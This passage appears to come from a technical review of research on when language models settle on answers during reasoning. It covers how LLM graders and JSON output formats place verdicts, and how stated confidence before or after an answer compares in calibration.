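In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made a model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They measured the probability of each forced answer and called the sentence with the largest increase the "commitment boundary". In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to emerge abruptly.

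Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the dataset. After the boundary, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but their forced answers stayed the same.

Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Their results therefore describe answers that formed during reasoning and can't show how many answers the models had settled on beforehand.

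They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, but changing half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so later text could override an answer reached earlier.

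Some of that effect may come from altering a restatement of the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and gave them to Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with an answer line but by only 4 points when they didn't, so the stated answer mattered far more than the final calculations.

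Before the boundary, models sometimes favoured an answer that they later dropped, and did so with considerable confidence (0.69 on average in gpt-oss-20b). Requiring a declaration at that point could do the most harm, because the model might commit to an answer it would otherwise have abandoned.

Diffusion models can show more directly when an answer is settled because they don't have to write in order. Devasier found that LLaDA-8B settled on its verdict about a factual claim within the first few steps of filling in its response, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first. That would explain why the requested order made little difference to the model's accuracy.

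Later text could still affect the early verdict. In the delay experiment from the previous section, waiting for a quarter of the justification did not reduce accuracy, but waiting for half reduced it to 79.2%. Devasier also gave LLaDA justifications that the model had written for wrong verdicts, hiding words such as "true" and "false", and let it choose a new verdict. It was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when a person had written the justification.

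### Inserting a declaration that opposes the answer

To test whether a declaration changes the answer, the experimenter has to insert one that goes against what the model would otherwise say. Detecting an answer early isn't enough, because a later declaration could still change it. If the answer is already settled, the model should give it anyway, and its explanation should ignore or contradict the declaration. If the declaration binds, the answer should move further toward what was declared than it does after a neutral phrase.

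When an experimenter inserts a verdict at the start of a response, that verdict is not the model's own, so the experimenter has to look at the conclusion the model reaches at the end. An inserted confidence score comes before the model's answer, so the experimenter can compare the answer directly.

Both predictions can hold for the same model. Suppose that an opposing declaration always lowers the log-odds of the model's preferred answer by the same amount, *c*:

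log-odds after the declaration = log-odds before − *c*

With *c* = 2, the effect depends heavily on how sure the model was to begin with:

| Probability of the preferred answer before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| 98% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 60% | 0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |

The same declaration barely affects the answer to an easy question but usually reverses the answer to a hard one. An experimenter who used only easy questions would therefore conclude that declarations merely report the answer, and one who used only hard questions would conclude that they bind it. Theron, for example, tested inserted scores only on problems that the language model solved some of the time, where this account predicts a large effect.

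Garcia ran a version of this test with verdicts. The models read a correct worked solution that ended with a wrong answer line, then gave their own answer. Most models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Smaller models may have just copied the last answer they saw, so the results are evidence that a stated answer can override sound reasoning, but weaker evidence that this happens when the model writes the answer itself.

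### Are easy answers settled and hard ones open?

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on broad exam questions (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could infer it from the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish.

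On GPQA, predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, more so for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Garcia's results on school mathematics also suggest that answers that depend on calculation form during the work, since fewer than 5% were fixed early. LLaDA showed the same pattern on the arithmetic problems in the previous section, filling in easy answers almost immediately and hard ones much later.

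But difficulty is an imperfect guide. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that confidence built up gradually less often as number puzzles got harder, because models struggled more to produce valid reasoning. So a model can be sure too early on hard questions too. On chemistry questions, premature confidence increased with model size across three Qwen3 models. How strongly a model favours an answer before the declaration is probably a better guide than how difficult the question looks.

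There is less evidence that answers detected early resist later text. Cox and colleagues tested this in five models by replacing each model's reasoning with either an ellipsis or a similar argument for the wrong answer. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Probe AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
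|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, and those answers rarely changed when the reasoning was missing. But they were the most likely to change when the reasoning was wrong. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer but will give it up when the text contains an argument against it. These results show that an answer isn't necessarily settled just because it can be predicted early. They don't show that a confidence score would have the same effect as a false argument, which is a much stronger intervention.

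None of these experiments measures how strongly a model favours its answer and then inserts a declaration that conflicts with that preference. An experimenter could compute δ for each question without a declaration, then insert high and low confidence scores and a neutral phrase, and compare the resulting changes at different values of δ. If declarations bind only when the model is undecided, the changes should be concentrated where δ is close to zero, which is also where users most need an honest statement of confidence.

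## Graders and fixed formats that demand the verdict early

In many products, software that needs a score or a completed form sets where the verdict goes in the response. It may require the verdict at the start, even when the question calls for step-by-step reasoning. This is most common with graders, which are language models that judge other models' responses, and with fixed output formats such as JSON.

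### How a grader gives its verdict

Developers use models as graders because human judges are slow and expensive. A grader may pick the better of two responses, or decide whether one response meets a criterion such as "tells the user to see a doctor". Developers use the verdicts to rank models or as a reward in training.

A grader can explain its verdict before or after giving it. A third method takes less compute because the grader writes nothing. The software computes the probabilities for the first token of the response and takes whichever verdict token, such as "A" or "B", is more probable. AlpacaEval 2.0, a system for ranking models, computes its main figure from the probabilities of a single token.

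The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the usual view that explanations make verdicts more accurate and closer to human judgment. But in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded Thai bar exam essays in a format that lists the tier and score before the justification.

### Reading only the first token

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested reading the verdict from the first token on five open graders of up to 8 billion parameters. Each grader saw pairs of responses in both orders, with a prompt that ended by asking for exactly one character. The first-token method took the more probable verdict token at the first position, even if the grader would have written something else there. For comparison, the study also let each grader write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500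 on a second try, and took the verdict from the text.

Graders told to begin with a verdict did not always do so. On JudgeBench, a set of technical questions that invite step-by-step work, three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with less than 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The share also varied with the response labels and the benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it was 49% when the responses were labeled X and Y, 32% when they were labeled 1 and 2, and zero on a benchmark of short instruction-following comparisons.

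Villuri and colleagues then pooled the 924 pairs on which a grader would not have led with a verdict, and counted how often swapping the two responses flipped the grader's preference, meaning that it chose the same position both times. The preference flipped on 89.7% of these pairs when read from the forced first token, and on 47.5% when read from the full text. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the grader chose whichever response came first.

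Accuracy barely moved. The two readings differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, although the largest difference was 6.7 points. Accuracy can stay the same because a flip always produces one right verdict and one wrong one. Let *f* be the share of pairs that flip, and let *s* be the share of the remaining pairs on which the grader picks the better response. Averaged over both orders:

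accuracy = ½ × *f* + *s* × (1 − *f*)

A grader that always picks the first response (*f* = 100%) and one that tosses a coin (*f* = 50%, *s* = 50%) are both right half the time. When *s* is 50%, *f* drops out of the formula. That is roughly what happened on the pairs where the grader did not start with a verdict, since both readings were near chance there. On the other pairs, the grader's first token was a verdict, so Villuri and colleagues used it for both readings.

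A developer would therefore miss position bias by checking only a grader's accuracy, and would exaggerate it by measuring it from first tokens. Across all JudgeBench pairs with the labels X and Y, Qwen3-8B's flip rate was 73.1% by first token, but 51.1% when verdicts from the model's text replaced the forced readings.

None of this is a commitment effect, because the software never puts the forced verdict back into the response. But the same experiment gives some evidence on commitment. For each of four graders, Villuri and colleagues took 300 pairs on which the grader did open with a verdict, and let it keep writing. The final verdict contradicted the opening one in 5.5% of readable responses from Qwen3-4B, 5.4% from Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% from Qwen3-8B and none from Llama. A model can overturn its opening verdict, as in the car wash example, but these graders rarely did. The first token may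 have influenced the final verdict, or it may have matched the verdict the grader would have reached anyway. Inserting the opposite verdict would distinguish these explanations.

The flip results come almost entirely from small Qwen3 models with hidden reasoning switched off. For such graders, Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token and generating more text only if that token is not a verdict. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the generation.

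### Grading with and without an explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used thirteen models as graders to compare answers to 650 questions, with every pair shown in both orders. In the main experiment, the graders explained before giving a verdict. A follow-up tested the effect of having them give only the verdict.

On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen graders were less consistent when they gave no explanation. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, some graders became less consistent and others more. The table shows, for six of the graders, the share of hard pairs on which swapping the order of the answers changed the outcome.

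| Grader | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker graders need the explanation and the best ones can do without it. The table doesn't fit this conclusion well. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini were among the three least consistent of the thirteen graders with explanations, yet their consistency improved the most without them. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a grader that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

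Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared graders that explained before giving a verdict, explained afterward, or gave only a verdict. This separates the effect of moving an explanation from the effect of removing it. The two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. The majority vote of three stronger models counted as the correct verdict.

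Verdict-first grading was the most accurate in five of eight settings. Compared with explaining first, it made graders more likely to decide that a criterion was met, so they passed more good answers but also more bad ones. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from greater leniency that happened to suit these questions.

In seven of eight settings, explanations also supported the verdict more often when they came after it. Zhang and colleagues count this as better quality, but a commitment effect would produce the same result, because a grader whose explanations support whatever verdict it has just given will score very well on agreement between the two, even when the verdict is wrong. It would be more useful to measure how often the explanation reveals a wrong verdict.

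In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards to train small models. With the 3-billion-parameter grader, verdict-first rewards produced the best model or tied for best in all eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, they did so in only four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a faulty explanation and then follow it to a wrong verdict.

That can't be the only reason. With the smaller grader, verdict-first grading also matched or beat verdict-only grading in every comparison, by up to 1.9 points, even though an explanation written after a verdict cannot influence it. The remaining possible reasons are the wording of the prompt, the advance notice that an explanation would follow, and chance. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

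*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also reports that its grader, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, agreed more closely with human ratings on a three-point scale when it gave the score before the explanation. Only the scores were needed, so putting them first also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

These results fit the earlier finding that reasoning first helps most when a verdict depends on a chain of steps. Deciding whether an answer mentions a side effect takes few steps, and neither comparison of order tested a longer task like deciding which of two mathematical proofs is correct.

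### How a format fixes the order of writing

JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields. A schema lists the fields a response must contain and the values each may take. One of Zhang and colleagues' criteria was whether a response tells an unconscious user to go to the hospital. For a response that advises staying at home, the grader could return either of these:

```
{"explanation": "The response advises staying at home.", "criteria_met": false}

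{"criteria_met": false, "explanation": "The response advises staying at home."}
```

Most programs treat the two as identical because they look up fields by name. But the model writes its reasoning before the verdict in the first and after it in the second.

A developer can request a schema in the prompt or enforce it. Enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format permits, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

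P(token | enforced) = P(token) ÷ total probability of all permitted tokens

If the explanation field comes first, the model must write the opening bracket and the field name, but it can then write almost any text before it closes the quotation and has to choose between "true" and "false". If the verdict field comes first, it must choose within a few tokens.

Rescaling can make a weak preference look like a decision. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 2%, "false" 1%, and the remaining 97% to words that would begin an explanation. After rescaling, "true" has a probability of 67%, although the model would most likely have begun an explanation. Forced first-token reading has the same problem, but here the token becomes part of the response, and everything that follows builds on it. The field name should reduce the problem, because "true" and "false" are the natural ways to continue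 after "criteria_met" and a colon. Villuri and colleagues mention a similar remedy, writing the start of the answer for the grader, but did not test it.

A tool call is a request from the model to run a function, with the function's inputs written as JSON. Developers can let the model decide whether to call a tool, or force it to call one. A model that is forced often writes the call with no text before it, so any reasoning it writes out has to go in the inputs.

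### What the format costs when there is room to reason

Even a schema that puts the reasoning first may lower accuracy. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions harmed reasoning, and that stricter ones did more harm. Later work disputed how general the harm is. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

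Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *The Format Tax*. They had ten models answer questions in mathematics, science and logic, either in free text or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The structured formats had a part for reasoning as well as one for the answer, so most of the performance loss the researchers found cannot come from having to answer without reasoning.

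All six open models lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points when the prompt only requested a format and 8.7 when the software also enforced it. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average from the request alone. The open models' structured responses tended to be shorter than their free-text ones, and correct answers most often turned wrong when the length changed a lot. Much of the accuracy loss seems to happen because the format changes how much working the model writes.

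Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from requesting the format, not enforcing it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it before any enforcement. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, concludes the opposite, based on results from three models on 200 school mathematics problems. The last row of the table gives Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on harder problems.

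| Model and problems | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (Verma) | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, school mathematics (Verma) | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (Verma) | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics (Lee and colleagues) | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Verma's conclusion rests mainly on Llama, which lost 25.3 points when the format was enforced, while the other two models lost 1.2 and 4.4. Verma's problems were also easy, and Fan found that requesting JSON changed accuracy on such problems by at most 4 points in each of four models. A request should therefore lower accuracy only slightly in Verma's test and more in Lee and colleagues'.

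Enforcing a JSON grammar also prevents a model from writing its working before the opening bracket, which it can still do when it is only asked for JSON. If Llama had been reasoning there, enforcement would have removed that reasoning along with the freedom of format. Comparing the lengths of its responses with and without enforcement would test this.

When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepted as valid text. With the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%.

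### What it costs to have no room to reason

Fan's experiments let us separate the harm caused by the format from the harm caused by leaving out the working. He gave 100 hard competition problems to several models and varied how much the JSON he requested had to contain. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Requested output | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
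| Free text, step by step | 56.3% | 59.0% | 86.0% |
| JSON with only an answer | 17.0% | 53.7% | 89.7% |
| JSON with one reasoning field | 58.7% | 58.3% | 90.3% |
| JSON with structured steps | 54.3% | 47.1% | 86.0% |
| JSON with a long nested schema | 42.3% | 36.3% | 55.3% |

The two drops are clearest in GPT-4o's results. Writing in JSON did not lower its score as long as there was a field for reasoning (58.7%, compared with 56.3% in free text). Removing that field lowered the score by 41.7 points. Replacing the single reasoning field with the long schema lowered it by 16.4 points, even though that schema called for plenty of working and put the final answer last.

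The other two models scored surprisingly well with only an answer field. The prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it, so they probably wrote out their working anyway. Haiku seems unlikely to have solved 89.7% of competition problems without any working.

The long schema lowered accuracy for more than one reason. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, close to its free-text score. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and a higher one hardly improved its accuracy. Fan also gave GPT-4o mini a prose prompt that asked for the same list of items without JSON. In that batch it scored 62.3% in ordinary free text, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the JSON. So about 9 of the 28 points it lost came from the extra demands, and about 19 from the format. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of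 brackets, quotation marks and field names competes with the mathematics, but he could not look inside these models to check.

He also compared the ways in which a product might obtain structured output from GPT-4o mini on these problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no schema | 51% | 436 |
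| Long schema requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The drop in JSON mode could be due to chance (p = .12), but the other two drops could not. Fan attributes the 10% to the absence of any free reasoning before the call. But the forced calls had a median length of 328 tokens, so the model was writing far more than a bare answer. The 10% probably reflects both the loss of free reasoning and the burden of the format. When the function call was optional, GPT-4o mini made it on only 8 of the 100 problems, and its accuracy was 57%.

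A fixed format can also keep a model from answering too early. Lee and colleagues found that when Nemotron 3 Nano solved logic puzzles in free text, it often began by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and its early entries led to further mistakes. The JSON format required it to reason in a dedicated field first. Its accuracy, 43.1% in free text, rose by 8.4 points when the prompt requested JSON and by 6.5 points when the software enforced it. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, guessed the answer without any working on 16% of the puzzles in free text, and a required reasoning field prevented this.

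Hidden reasoning removes much of the problem, because the model can reason before the format applies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it significantly improved structured answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. Its accuracy was 96.2% in free text, 91.0% in JSON and 94.7% in JSON with extended thinking, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

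### Checking a schema before using it

Developers should look at the raw text of some responses, because parsed JSON no longer shows the order in which the model wrote the fields. The order can also change by accident if any software along the way sorts the fields alphabetically, which puts "criteria_met" before "explanation" and "answer" before "reasoning".

The main test is to run the same questions with the verdict field first, with the reasoning field first and in free text, using the exact model and enforcement settings planned for the product. Counting changed verdicts and repeating each condition, as described earlier, will reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. If the reasoning field holds much less text than the free response did, the schema may have limited the model's reasoning despite including a field for it. Cut-off responses need a separate count, since raising the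 token limit may be enough to fix them. For a grader that compares two responses, the test should also swap their order.

A schema should also let the model decline. If a verdict field accepts only "true" and "false", constrained decoding makes the model choose one even when it is unsure. Forced tool calls also remove the option to decline. Verma found that when none of the available functions applied, Mistral-7B still called one in 54% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 8.5%, and forcing a call would raise both figures to 100%.

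If the schema lowers accuracy and the model has no hidden reasoning, the developer can have the model answer in free text in one call and copy that answer into the required fields in a second. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened only two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. The order of the fields then matters much less, because the model has already given its verdict before it fills them in. The developer should still compare the verdicts from the two calls on a sample, in case the second call changes the answer.

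## Choosing whether to ask for confidence before or after the answer

A developer needs to know how good a confidence score is, as well as whether asking for it early harms the answer. The score's quality depends on its position, because a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer to assess.

### Two probabilities

Finlay and colleagues define what a perfectly calibrated model would state in each position:

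confidence before = P(correct | question)

confidence after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

If a model is asked for its confidence before answering, the correct value is the share of attempts in which it would solve the question, which is the same for every attempt. If it is asked afterward, the correct value is the chance that the answer it gave is right, and this can vary between attempts.

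Suppose a model works on 100 algebra problems, each of which it solves in 60% of attempts. Before answering each one, it states 60% confidence. After answering, it checks its solution by substituting it into the equation, though it sometimes makes mistakes in the check. It then states 90% if the check succeeds and 30% if it fails.

| When the model states confidence | Stated | Problems | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
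| Before answering | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| After a successful check | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| After a failed check | 30% | 50 | 15 |

The confidence scores given before and after the answer are both perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 30 points on every problem. The later score is more useful, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.50 for the early score, and a Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.24.

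The difference in Brier score follows a simple rule. If both scores are calibrated, and the later one also takes account of everything behind the earlier one, then:

Brier score before − Brier score after = average of (confidence after − confidence before)²

In the example, that is 0.3², or 0.09. A squared number can't be negative, so a calibrated model never does worse by stating its confidence after answering. If a real model scores worse that way, it must be misjudging its answers, because it has lost no information by waiting.

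When a model reasons before its visible response, even a confidence score at the start of that response estimates P(correct | question, reasoning). By then the model has probably reached its answer, so the score is close to one given after the answer and saves little computation. To get an estimate from before the model has reasoned, a developer has to ask for it in a separate request and tell the model not to solve the problem. Even then, the model may solve it in its hidden reasoning.

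### Stated confidence without special training

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) is the broadest comparison of the two positions. Kale tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of up to 32 billion parameters on factual questions, logic and mathematics. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem, answered it, and then rated the answer. Kale used a separate prompt for each step, so the study compares the quality of the scores, not their effect on the answers.

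Confidence given after the answer was usually better than confidence given before it, but only modestly. Across the open models, average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.66 on factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.59 on logic and from 0.59 to 0.62 on mathematics. The two commercial models gained most on mathematics, where their average rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Kale attributes this to long solutions revealing information that the question alone does not. But nearly all of the commercial models' gain on mathematics came from Claude, and the open models gained no more on mathematics than on the other subjects.

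In October, Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, reported results for the same two commercial models in more detail.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
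| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

This is probably not an independent replication. The two papers describe different question sets, yet 22 of these 24 figures agree once rounded. The two exceptions are ECE values for logic, which the July paper gives as 0.38 for GPT-5.4 before answering and 0.27 for Claude after answering. The Claude value would make its calibration better after answering instead of worse.

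The October figures are more plausible because they fit the Brier scores published with them. A Brier score consists mainly of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, plus up to 0.25 for how mixed the results are at each confidence level. Claude's Brier score after answering was 0.456, so the squared gaps must contribute at least about 0.21. A gap of 0.47 at every confidence level would contribute 0.22, while a gap of 0.27 would contribute only 0.07.

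If the October figures are right, Claude estimated its chances of solving logic puzzles correctly more accurately before attempting them than after, by all three measures (its Brier score worsened from 0.316 to 0.456). By the rule above, the cause must be a bias in how it rates finished answers.

Results from older models are also mixed. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, either without answering or after answering. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

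| Model | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.591 | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.582 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.742 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.653 | 0.736 | 0.544 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.631 | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.629 |

Asking for confidence after the answer did better for five of the six models on MMLU but for only three on TriviaQA, where it did much worse for Gemma. The choice hardly matters on MMLU, since most of the scores in both positions are close to 0.5, which is what random guessing would get.

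### What the network knows before it answers

Poor early scores don't mean the question contains too little information. Kale also trained linear probes to predict from the open models' activations whether an answer would be right. One set used activations from the request for an early score, when the model had seen only the question, and another used activations from the request for a later score.

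| AUROC, average of five open models | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before answering | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Stated after answering | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe before answering | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Probe after answering | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

A probe given only the question predicted errors slightly better than the model's own rating of its finished answer. This shows that the models' activations contain information about likely errors that their stated confidence leaves out. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kale trained each probe on about a thousand questions with known results, while the models received no training in stating confidence. Probes also require access to the activations, so developers can't use them on models available only through a company's interface.

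Kale narrowed the gap between early and later probes by training an early predictor to imitate the later probe instead of directly predicting whether the answer was right. This recovered 66% of the difference in AUROC on factual questions, 59% on logic and 32% on mathematics. The predictor transferred to new question sets of the same type but not reliably from one type to another, such as from trivia to mathematics.

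Liu and colleagues similarly found that classifiers trained on activations from the first token of the answer ranked answers better than both kinds of stated confidence for all six models on MMLU and for four of the six on TriviaQA.

### How a later score arises

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* offers a reason why a confidence rating might be better if it comes after the answer. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon.

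The network could compute its rating at the colon, from the question and answer. Or it could assess the answer earlier, at the line break, and retrieve the result at the colon. The request comes after the line break, so any assessment there would happen before the network is asked for one.

The readout in the first section explained about 75% of the variance in stated confidence at the line break and about 20% just before the answer, which fits the second possibility. The experimenters changed the activations to test whether the network uses this information.

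| Intervention | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Add a direction for high or low confidence at the line break | It rose or fell; the same method had no effect just before the answer or one token after the line break |
| Erase the answer, then restore the original activations at the line break | It dropped to the lowest level, then partly recovered |
| Replace the line break's activations with an average | The rating was partly disrupted |
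| Swap the line break's activations between a high-confidence and a low-confidence question | It moved toward the other question's level, beyond the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence |
| Stop the colon from drawing on the question and answer | About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control |
| Stop the colon from drawing on the line break | About 21% of ratings changed |

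Together, these results are good evidence that the network assesses an answer as soon as it is complete. The assessment reflects more than the answer's probability, since six measures based on token probabilities combined explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence.

The line break is probably not the only token that carries the information behind the rating. Restoring its activations brought back only part of the rating, and blocking the colon's access to it had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information also passed through other tokens between them. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the reasoning tokens carried the same information, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

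A model that states its confidence first can't use this assessment, which doesn't exist yet. The weak signal before the answer is consistent with the success of question-only probes, because the 20% measures how well the activations predict the rating the model will later state, whereas the probes predict whether the answer will be right.

### Models overrate answers presented as their own

A confidence score given after the answer can draw on more information, but it is open to a bias that an earlier score avoids. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question with an answer, placed the answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: as the probability of the word "true" when they asked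 whether the answer was correct, as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

The table shows how much higher confidence was, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The open models are Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in two sizes.

| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
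| Six open models, MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| Six open models, school mathematics | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The averages combine very different results from different models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the effect was 0.015 for the larger Llama model and 0.354 for the larger Qwen model. Flattery of the user can't explain the result, since it would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

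In the main MMLU test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time. The model would not have chosen most of these answers, so the test measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model rather than the effect of the model having produced it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, such as "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the effect.

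Attributing the options to the user improved calibration in that test, lowering average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261 depending on the method. But three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved ECE. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it totaled 198% to 315% when they appeared in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's, so a lot of overconfidence remained.

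Kim and Kang tested whether a model favors its own answers when it isn't told whose they are. They inserted various answers after "Guess:" in the model's turn and let the model write only the probability. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than a wrong answer from another model, and about as high as the correct one. All the answers appeared in the same turn, so attribution can't explain this difference. Kim and Kang suggest that the model may simply believe its own answer, which is presumably why it gave that answer.

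Their other results show that a later rating may depend little on correctness. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. They rated the correct answer lower in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. The gap was larger between two forms of the same correct answer. When a trivia answer had several accepted forms, the models rated the standard form 0.114 higher than another accepted form. Answers that didn't fit the question at all averaged only 0.183, so the models did not rate everything highly.

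### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

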